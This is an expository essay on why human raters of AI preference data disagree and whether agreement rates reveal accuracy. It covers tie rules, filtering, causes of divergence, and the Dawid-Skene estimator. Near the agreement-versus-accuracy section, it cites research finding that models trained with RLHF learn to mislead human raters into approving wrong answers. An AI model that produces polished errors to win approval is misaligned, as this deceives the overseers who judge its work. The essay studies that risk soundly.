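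NVIDIA banned ties because it wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Its guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference also told raters to pick the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. This is a sensible way to discourage padding, but it also means that raters can agree on a close call because they read the same instruction.

Tie rules matter even more when researchers first combine several ratings into one label. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref to test whether experts and crowdworkers produce different labels. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. A pool of two has a majority only when both people give the same answer, and the two experts gave different answers 50.1 percent of the time. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The experts and crowdworkers gave different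 labels on 23.6 percent of these and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In most of the other mismatches, then, one pool had called a tie.

Jha also tried four ways of resolving disagreements within a pool. In the table, the order of the letters shows which answer takes precedence when two raters in a pool differ.

| Rule for a split pool | Comparisons counted | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
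|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 2,885 | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 10,461 | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 10,461 | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 10,461 | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 10,461 | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The 2.5 and 9.2 percent figures count the same reversals, about 265 of them. If a split counts as a tie, a pool has a winner only when both its members agree, so the same reversals are divided by a larger total, which gives 2.5 percent. The 29.8 percent figure is inflated because its rule also counts some splits as reversals. Suppose one expert picks A, the other picks B, and both crowdworkers pick B. Under that rule, the experts' label is A and the crowdworkers' label is B, so the case counts as a reversal even though three of the four people chose B.

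The 9.2 percent could arise even if experts and crowdworkers had the same standards, because two pairs of people from a single pool would also contradict each other sometimes. Suppose every rater picks the more popular response 65 percent of the time, the other response 15 percent of the time, and a tie 20 percent of the time. Two raters then agree 48.5 percent of the time, close to the experts' actual rate. Among comparisons where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs give different labels 23 percent of the time and opposite winners 8 percent of the time. These figures are close to Jha's results, although the model assumes no difference between the pools. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the match is only suggestive, but ordinary disagreement between individuals could explain most of the reversals.

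Jha's ranking of the six models was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers', except under one of the rules. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average over thousands of comparisons. Jha warns against relying too much on this. Switching rater pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two adjacent models were only 0.8 points apart, with a 38 percent chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that switching pools would change at least one position 28 percent of the time with six models, 86 percent of the time with ten, and almost always with twenty.

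A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence of the quality of its training data. The same applies to language models used as judges. Jha tested three, and their agreement with the crowdworkers' majority was 3.7 to 6.9 points higher than with the experts' majority. Developers who report that their automated judge matches human opinion should therefore specify which group of people they compared it with.

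### Paying for agreement

Raters can also learn to agree because their work depends on it. For *BeaverTails*, a dataset about harmful requests, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University hired about 70 of roughly 200 candidates through a data-labeling company. Each person hired had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90 percent of a test. The company's reviewers checked each batch of work, and the researchers then inspected at least a tenth of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of what they saw.

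BeaverTails rejected all of its raters' work for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent. InstructGPT's screening test had also selected raters for agreement with researchers, but BeaverTails kept up the pressure to agree throughout the project.

Agreement improved partly because the researchers restructured the task, not just because raters obeyed instructions. At first, raters judged in one pass whether an exchange was safe and which responses were better, and they struggled to decide what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful question. The researchers then split the work into two stages, and the first asked yes-or-no questions about 14 kinds of harm. They report that this change alone raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent.

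The 90 percent target is for agreement with researchers, and it is much higher than the rate at which two raters preferred the same response. Raters agreed with each other 81.7 percent of the time on whether an exchange was safe, 62.4 percent on which response was more helpful, and 60.9 percent on which was less harmful. The last figure is low given that raters received the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, which settled some comparisons in advance.

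A match with the researchers' standard also doesn't mean that a response was true. Under the guidelines, raters were to ignore correctness when ranking helpfulness, and in the safety stage they were to consider facts only if they concerned personal safety, law or morality. In one example from the guidelines, a response to a question about January 6th describes a made-up Ukrainian election, but it was labeled safe because the error is harmless. Raters who approved it were following instructions, and would have agreed with the researchers.

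### One question or two

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from the same university, tested the effect of asking for one overall preference. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in some detail. The refusal is safer but the answer is more helpful, so a rater who must pick one has to decide how much each quality matters.

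The researchers had raters judge responses from the first round of the project on helpfulness and safety separately, and also collected a single overall preference. Raters agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, but only 61.7 percent on the overall question. The researchers approved at least 90 percent of the raters' work when the questions were separate, but less than 80 percent when they used the single question.

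This is good evidence that some disagreement comes from the form of the question, because two people who see the same strengths and weaknesses can still weigh them differently. The size of the effect is less certain, and splitting the question evidently does not guarantee high agreement. BeaverTails also asked about helpfulness and harm separately, but its agreement rates of 62.4 and 60.9 percent are within a point of the 61.7 percent for the combined question in Safe RLHF.

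Asking separate questions about helpfulness and harm also leaves the developer, rather than each rater, to decide how to trade one against the other. Safe RLHF trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then set a limit on harm during the final training. Leaving this to the developer may well be better, but the higher agreement rates do not mean that people agree about the trade-off.

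### What filtering is good for

NVIDIA filtered its data to train better reward models, and filtering makes sense for that purpose because a reward model also learns from careless ratings. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with an accepted winner. It scored 88.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2, 73.9 percent with Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset, and 66.1 percent with the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per response. HelpSteer2 also drew on stronger models and different prompts, so filtering can't explain all of the improvement, but a small dataset with several ratings per response clearly worked well for training a reward model.

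The researchers knew that their filter discarded subjective disagreements as well as misunderstandings, so they chose the 2-point limit for HelpSteer2 as a compromise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* likewise says that a wide spread could mean the task was too subjective or raters missed something important.

Filtering changes what kappa measures. Before filtering, kappa estimates how closely two raters from the same pool would agree on a new comparison. Afterward, it describes only the labels the researchers kept, and it would be high even if the next two raters disagreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues credit their kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but we can't tell how much each contributed without the kappa from before filtering.

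Filtering can also remove the one rater who noticed a mistake. Suppose three raters give scores of 1, 2 and 2 in favor of a neatly explained program, and a fourth runs the code, finds that it fails, and gives −3. The researchers drop the fourth score as an outlier and keep three scores that agree the broken program is better.

The rule for invalid responses works differently. HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole comparison if one rater marks "neither is valid", even when the others pick a favorite. NVIDIA's guidelines give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., both wrong. If only one rater checks and marks them invalid, removing the comparison protects the reward model from a bad label, but it also excludes from the published kappa a case in which most of the raters missed the error.

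## When raters disagree, what do they disagree about?

Most disagreements seem to be about length, formatting and what the user wanted, according to Zhang and colleagues, who looked for the causes in samples of divided comparisons. They listed errors in the responses as a cause in 14 percent of cases in one dataset and 24 percent in another. Raters also contradict themselves fairly often, so they would disagree on some comparisons even if they all had the same tastes.

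### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues used the individual ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, from which they also calculated their unfiltered kappas. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all had marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this rule, 39 percent of comparisons diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter rule requiring strong preferences on both sides, the figures are 11 and 15 percent, so it isn't clear which dataset is more divisive.

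The researchers built their list of causes from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on gold or silver necklaces in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pot styles as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
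| Taste in writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal or another | Two ways of objecting to a racist question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| What the model can do | Declining a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
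| Errors | A group theory answer that recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because one comparison can have several causes. If one response is longer, uses headings and contains a mistake, the comparison counts in three rows. Refusals matter much more in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests.

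Three authors then labeled 50 new comparisons from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, close to the linguists' minimum of 0.67.

The authors inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. If the longer of two responses also gave a false date, the authors would list both length and error, but a rater who chose the shorter response may have done so for either reason. The authors note that errors can be hard to detect and that raters can differ over how much an error matters, but the error row combines both situations. The authors could also have missed some errors themselves. Their broad conclusion still seems sound to me, because length alone came up two to three times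 as often as errors. The exact shares are less certain, because in a sample of 100, a share of 24 percent has a margin of error of about eight points.

### The same person, asked twice

If raters disagreed only because of stable differences in taste, each rater's own judgments would be consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students judging each comparison. The students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose between the two responses, with "no preference" allowed.

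A student's scores and choices gave the same result 60 percent of the time, about as often as two students who both chose directly agreed (59 percent). Many of the mismatches involve a tie, however. A student's scores and choice gave opposite winners in 12 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for two students choosing directly.

Which comparisons divided the students also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two raters per item, which items count as ambiguous depends a good deal on chance. Even so, the low overlap is evidence that which prompts divide raters depends partly on how the developer asks the question.

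Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone scored the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

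They concluded that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases. In another 14, they thought the rater had made up a preference on the spot, as when someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. They sorted the cases partly by subject matter, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in the "no opinion" group.

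We can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers picked them for having large gaps. The paper also reports that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20 percent, had inconsistent scores. But 71 of those pairs differed in the prompt or the response, so a rater may have had good reason to score the two items differently.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains about 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

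### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for the raters in PluriHarms, using themes of harm such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary. When the researchers kept only raters with low ratios, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

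This ratio doesn't compare two scores for the same prompt, so it is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts. A careful rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 95 will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives both a 90, if the two raters' scores on other themes vary equally.

The 18.6 percent also needs some care, because the filter removes half the raters rather than a few careless ones, and removing the other half changes verdicts too. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters, either from the whole pool or from one half of it. The majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the half with lower ratios, and for 11 when they used only the half with higher ratios.

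Raters with low ratios scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their ratings makes the labels stricter. Stricter labels are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Watching raters read

Another way to study disagreement is to record what raters look at. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons in which raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it. Three people judged each comparison, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25.

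Raters re-read text in 54 percent of trials, most often in the response they went on to choose. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These patterns could help a developer separate hesitant choices from confident ones, but they don't show that hesitation causes disagreement, since closely matched responses would produce both.

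The recordings are less useful for telling whether a rater missed something. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially responses they rejected. If a response goes wrong in its last line and a rater never uncovered that line, we can be fairly sure they missed the mistake rather than forgave it. But if they did uncover it, they may have read the words without noticing the mistake. Raters read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58 percent) or disagreed (57 percent). Skimming therefore wasn't linked to disagreement, perhaps because people tend to skip the same parts.

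The method also changes the behavior it records. In a pilot, some participants complained that uncovering the text with a mouse slowed them down.

### Noise or real difference

There are two common views of disagreement. The first is that it is noise, which *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label". On this view, raters disagree because they get tired, misread the instructions or click the wrong button, so a developer should fix the instructions, take a majority vote or discard the doubtful labels. NVIDIA's filters follow this approach.

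On the other view, disagreement is information about what different people want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that combining labels determines which interpretations of a request a model can learn from. If 60 percent of users want a short answer and 40 percent want a long one, a majority vote records only that short answers are better. The paper adds that even methods designed to respect diversity can fail if they select one acceptable answer and drop the rest.

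Few people hold either view about every task. *Maximizing Signal* treats disagreement as noise when it comes from mistakes, and as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The findings that raters contradict themselves complicate both views. A developer who wants to preserve each rater's values gains nothing by keeping three different scores that one person gave to "Hi there!" A majority vote won't remove an error that raters share, such as a snap judgment in favor of confident wording.

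### Does agreement make better training data?

If disagreement is mostly noise, training a reward model only on comparisons that raters agree about should improve it. Gooding and Mansoor tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), using the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 work. Some of those comparisons had many raters. In one, 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, and in another all 22 chose the same summary.

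Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection. The set with a spread of levels produced the most accurate model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the spread again gave the best results, measured by word overlap with reference summaries. They argue that people agree when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality.

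They also checked how well each reward model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
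| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the spread was best at coherence and relevance, but it scored 0.40 lower than the high-agreement model on factual consistency, meaning whether a summary matches its source. That gap would be a serious drawback for anyone worried about raters missing false claims, but much of it may be due to chance. The model trained on the random set scored 0.69 on factual consistency, 0.34 higher than the spread model, even though Gooding and Mansoor describe the two sets as having a similar mix of agreement levels.

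*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of developing chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports a more direct test. Three raters judged each pair of responses, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data. The first had only unanimous pairs, the second kept all three labels for each pair, including conflicting ones, and the third used one label per pair, picked at random. Tested on unanimous pairs, one type of reward model scored 70.9, 70.6 and 71.0 percent respectively, and another type scored 72.9, 72.1 and 72.5 percent. Without this training, both scored about 67 percent.

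Training only on unanimous pairs made almost no difference. The unanimous set was necessarily smaller, which suggests that each pair in it improved the model somewhat more, but each also required three labels. The raters were judging engagement, and the researchers caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Agreement mattered more in the test data. When each test pair had one randomly chosen label, the trained models barely beat the untrained ones, because the labels were too noisy to show the improvement.

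Other results favor removing some data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data into robust, ambiguous and non-robust. A language model did better after RLHF when its reward model was trained only on the robust comparisons than when it was trained on all of them. But Anthropic had collected only one label per comparison, so the sorting couldn't have been based on whether raters agreed. The result shows that some labels are harmful to train on, but these may not be the ones raters would dispute.

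*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. The team could avoid this by first writing down what each preference was about and using that to keep conflicting preferences apart. This result fits real differences in preference at least as well as it fits noise, because two contradictory labels may both make sense once the reason for each is known.

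Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's majority labels to predict helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points when they disagreed on one, and 0.86 points when most called a tie. The model therefore favored one response nearly as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, so a language model trained with it would learn to write for one side of the disagreement.

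They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. On MultiPref, these models predicted individual raters' choices with 66.4 percent accuracy, against 66.3 percent for a standard model trained on majority labels. Given one comparison that had strongly divided the raters and one on which they had agreed, they could pick out the divided one about 62 percent of the time, while the standard model did slightly worse than a coin toss. Keeping the disagreement thus gave the models extra information without visibly reducing their accuracy, although 62 percent is modest. Using disagreement to soften the training labels may help less. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model trained on such labels scored 0.4 points lower than an ordinary one on the benchmark RewardBench 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

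These experiments give developers good reason not to train only on the comparisons that divide raters most, but no clear reason to discard every comparison that divides them. They are weaker evidence about what disagreement consists of, because random mistakes largely average out, so a model can learn well from mixed data even if much of the disagreement is noise. Most of these tests also measure success against more human labels, which may contain the same mistakes as the training data.

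### When a split means that someone missed an error

Two figures from Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how often errors and disagreement occur together. In MultiPref, raters diverged on 39 percent of comparisons, and 14 percent of those involved an error, so about 5.5 percent of all comparisons had both. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives 5.8 percent. Some of the raters in these cases were probably fooled, but others may have seen the error and thought it minor. The calculation also leaves out comparisons where every rater missed the error and agreed.

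The number of votes on each side isn't enough to tell whether raters split because some made a mistake or because their tastes differ. Suppose each rater has a 30 percent chance of missing that the median program never sorts its list and choosing that program, while everyone who sees the bug chooses the other one. Four raters will then split about 75 percent of the time. If 30 percent of people prefer the poem in rhyming couplets to the one that jokes about a goldfish's memory, four raters will split just as often, with the same mix of three-to-one and two-to-two votes. A majority vote usually corrects the mistake about the program, but for the poems it only overrules a minority with different taste.

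A developer can learn more by asking the raters to review their disagreements. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did this for labels describing what toxic Reddit comments imply. Three raters reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments while looking at one another's answers. They marked each disagreement as an error, as different answers that were both correct, as a real difference in interpretation, or under another category if none of these fit. Depending on the question, the raters had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments. After they corrected errors and set aside compatible answers, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question.

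Errors accounted for 2 to 21 percent of comments, depending on the question. Nobody could have worked this out from the original votes. The same approach should work for preference data, where it could help show which raters had been fooled. It depends on someone in the group having found the flaw, and on the others changing their minds because they see it too, rather than to go along with the group.

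## Can an agreement rate show that raters were fooled?

An agreement rate alone can't show that raters were fooled, because raters who nearly all pick the wrong response agree as often as raters who nearly all pick the right one. But a low rate limits how many comparisons can have fooled nearly everyone. Comparing agreement within each of two rater pools to agreement between them can also reveal mistakes that only one pool makes.

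### Why right and wrong look the same

The argument concerns comparisons between two responses of which one is right, like the two programs for finding a median. Let *t* be the chance that a rater from the pool picks the wrong response. Two raters who judge independently are both wrong with probability *t*² and both right with probability (1 − *t*)², so

P(two raters agree) = *t*² + (1 − *t*)²

Swapping *t* and 1 − *t* doesn't change the agreement rate. Two raters agree 82 percent of the time whether one rater in ten overlooks the missing sort and picks the broken program (*t* = 0.1) or nine in ten do (*t* = 0.9).

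Hiring more raters doesn't show whether they were fooled. A developer who collected a thousand judgments of one pair might learn that raters split 900 to 100, but not which group was right.

The two cases have different causes. Careless raters who click at random bring *t* toward 0.5 but never above it. For *t* to reach 0.9, something has to lead raters to choose the wrong response, such as a worked example that happens to come out right. A high *t* therefore means that raters were fooled, or that they all misread the instructions in the same way.

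Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, found the same symmetry among computer programs that sort items into two categories. If every program's error rate *e* becomes 1 − *e*, the programs' agreement rates don't change. The researchers get a unique answer by assuming that each program is right more than half the time. That assumption is reasonable for most raters too, but it doesn't help much here, because a rater can be right on most comparisons and still be fooled on the rest.

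### How much accuracy can vary

A published agreement rate is an average over many comparisons, each with its own *t*. Call this average *A*, and call the raters' mean accuracy *M*. The agreement formula can be rearranged as

2 × P(two raters agree) − 1 = (1 − 2*t*)²

so 2*A* − 1 is the average of (1 − 2*t*)² over all the comparisons. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the average of 1 − 2*t* is 2*M* − 1. Therefore (2*M* − 1)² is at most 2*A* − 1, which gives

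0.5 − √(2*A* − 1)/2 ≤ *M* ≤ 0.5 + √(2*A* − 1)/2

InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6 percent is consistent with any accuracy from 16 to 84 percent, and the 63 percent in Anthropic's 2022 paper is consistent with any accuracy from 24 to 76 percent. Suppose *t* is 0.164 on some comparisons and 0.836 on the others. Agreement is 72.6 percent on both kinds, so changing the proportion of each changes accuracy but not the published figure.

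These ranges assume that every comparison has a right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference data typically have no true label. Allowing for this widens the range. If half of InstructGPT's comparisons were matters of taste with 60 percent agreement, the half with right answers would need 85.2 percent agreement to produce the published average. Accuracy on that half could then be anywhere from 8 to 92 percent.

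Researchers who convert agreement into accuracy usually report only the upper end of the range. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, asked people which of two story summaries was more like a third. Two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67 percent, which puts the upper end for rater accuracy at 79 percent. The researchers estimated 78 percent because they also allowed for a habit of picking whichever story came first. They calculated that two raters who agree are right almost 92 percent of the time. They expected 78 percent accuracy on items where the first two raters disagreed and a third decided, which makes 89 percent for the whole dataset.

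Hatzel and colleagues say this requires all the raters to be equally accurate and all the items to be equally hard. They say neither is quite true, so 89 percent is an upper bound. Without those assumptions, 67 percent agreement is compatible with accuracy as low as 21 percent. The habit of picking the first story is a small shared error. Both raters saw the stories in the same order and chose the first about 58 percent of the time, so some of their agreement had nothing to do with the stories.

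An accuracy of 21 percent is hard to believe, but ruling out the bottom of the range takes a weaker assumption than justifying the top. If raters are better than chance on average, InstructGPT's range shrinks to 50 to 84 percent. A stronger assumption is that no comparison fools more than half the pool. Then 1 − 2*t* always lies between 0 and 1, so it is at least as large as its square, and *M* can't be lower than *A*. Accuracy would then be 73 to 84 percent for InstructGPT and 63 to 76 percent for Anthropic. We can therefore infer quite a lot about accuracy from agreement once we assume that most raters are never fooled by the same thing, but that is the assumption in doubt.

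### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a developer measures agreement early in a project, when the model makes many kinds of mistakes and each rater misses a few of them. Each rater has a 0.2 chance of choosing wrongly on every comparison, so two raters agree 68 percent of the time and each is right 80 percent of the time.

After more training, the obvious mistakes are gone. On 70 percent of comparisons the better response is now easy to spot, and *t* falls to 0.1. On the other 30 percent, the worse response contains a polished error that nine raters in ten miss, so *t* is 0.9. Agreement is 82 percent on both kinds of comparison, but overall accuracy is 66 percent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

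| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 82% |
| Kappa, assuming an even split | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 66% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three raters | 90% | 69% |
| Accuracy where three raters are unanimous | 98% | 70% |

A developer who saw only the first two rows would probably conclude that the raters had improved. If *t* had fallen to 0.1 on every comparison, agreement would also be 82 percent, and accuracy would have risen to 90 percent.

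The last two rows show how well the usual remedies work before and after the change. Before it, raters' mistakes are scattered, so a majority vote removes half of them and keeping only unanimous comparisons removes nearly all. Afterward, neither removes many, because the raters who are wrong are in the majority.

I made these numbers up as an illustration, and agreement and accuracy could easily rise together in a real project. But the mechanism is plausible. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a higher false approval rate after RLHF than before it.

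### What a low agreement rate rules out

Comparisons that fool nearly everyone produce high agreement, so a dataset with low agreement can't contain too many of them. If *t* is at least 0.9 on a comparison, two raters agree on it at least 82 percent of the time. On any other two-way comparison they agree at least half the time, since *t*² + (1 − *t*)² is never below 0.5. If *s* is the share of comparisons with *t* of at least 0.9, then *A* is at least 0.82*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), and so

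*s* ≤ (*A* − 0.5) / 0.32

The limit is 41 percent at Anthropic's agreement rate and 71 percent at InstructGPT's. The same reasoning works for other thresholds:

| Share of raters fooled by a comparison | Most such comparisons possible at 63% agreement | At 72.6% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 72% | No limit |
| At least 90% | 41% | 71% |
| At least 95% | 32% | 56% |
| All | 26% | 45% |

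These limits are generous because they assume that raters choose at random on the remaining comparisons. If raters were instead wrong a fifth of the time on those comparisons, the limit for InstructGPT would fall from 71 percent to 33 percent.

The limit holds even when some comparisons are matters of taste, because two raters from one pool agree on those at least half the time too. It therefore applies in more cases than the range for accuracy does. But it requires unfiltered judgments, so a developer can't apply it to agreement calculated after dropping the raters who disagreed. At 82 percent agreement there is no limit, because every comparison could have fooled nine raters in ten.

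This gives Anthropic's "poor" 63 percent an odd advantage. It leaves less room for widespread fooling than a rate of 80 percent would. But comparisons that nearly everyone gets *right* count toward the same limit, so a low rate rules out a large number of easy, correct judgments too. (The 63 percent is also agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, so the calculation assumes that both groups make the same mistakes equally often.)

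### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a well-known method for estimating each rater's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene devised it for patient records, which may contain different answers to the same question.

It seems surprising that this could work at all, but three raters are enough if their mistakes are independent. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. A formula equivalent to one from Platanios and colleagues gives rater 1's error rate *e*₁:

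(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

where *a*₁₂ is the agreement rate between raters 1 and 2, and so on. Rater 1 is therefore right 90 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two. The mirror-image solution of 10, 20 and 30 percent fits equally well, and we reject it only because we assume that raters do better than chance.

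The Dawid-Skene method extends this idea to any number of raters and categories, and lets a rater be better at recognizing one category than another. It goes back and forth between two estimates:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label when the answer was A and when it was B. Also count how common each answer is.
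3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item's answer is A. Multiply how common A is by the chance that each rater would give the label they gave if A were correct. Do the same for B, then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item partly as A and partly as B according to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* works through an example of step 3. Category 1 is the right answer for 20 percent of items and category 2 for 80 percent. Two mediocre raters label an item as category 1, and a better rater labels it as category 2. The result is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89 percent, even though two of the three raters chose category 1.

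This method improves on counting votes when raters differ in skill. A rater who gives the same answer regardless of the item has no influence on the result, and one who favors a particular label can still provide useful information once the method has estimated that bias. Passonneau and Carpenter used it on crowdworkers' judgments of which sense a word had in a sentence. They obtained confident labels for many sentences even when trained raters had agreed poorly about the word.

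### Why shared errors defeat the method

Step 3 multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their answers are independent once the right answer is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. The assumption fails when raters share an error. If nine raters in ten miss the bug in the median program, the method starts with the wrong answer. Step 2 then counts the rater who found the bug as mistaken, and step 3 gives that rater's opinion less weight.

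In the example where agreement rose to 82 percent, raters split nine to one, on average, on every comparison. With enough raters, Dawid-Skene would estimate each rater's accuracy at 90 percent, when it is actually 66 percent. No test of the model's fit could detect this error, because independent raters who were 90 percent accurate would produce the same pattern of votes.

Shared errors are easier to detect when only some raters make them, but even then the checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They analyzed about half a million datasets with a Dawid-Skene-type model that treated the tests as independent. The model typically overstated the share of ill patients that the two related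 tests detect. The median error was 9 percentage points, and the bulk of errors ranged up to 40 points. Standard checks identified the related pair only 10 to 12 percent of the time and flagged the two unrelated tests 50 to 65 percent of the time.

Independence can be a fair assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared different ways of reading the same genetic variant and found no convincing evidence that their errors were related. Platanios and colleagues had some success without assuming independence, by looking for the error rates that fit the observed agreement while keeping errors as independent as possible. For four programs that classify noun phrases, their estimates were within half a percentage point of the true error rates on average. Under strict independence, the estimates for three of those programs were off by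 nearly 3 points on average. But the four programs relied on different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs around it. For four programs that interpret brain scans, their method's estimates were off by 11 points on average.

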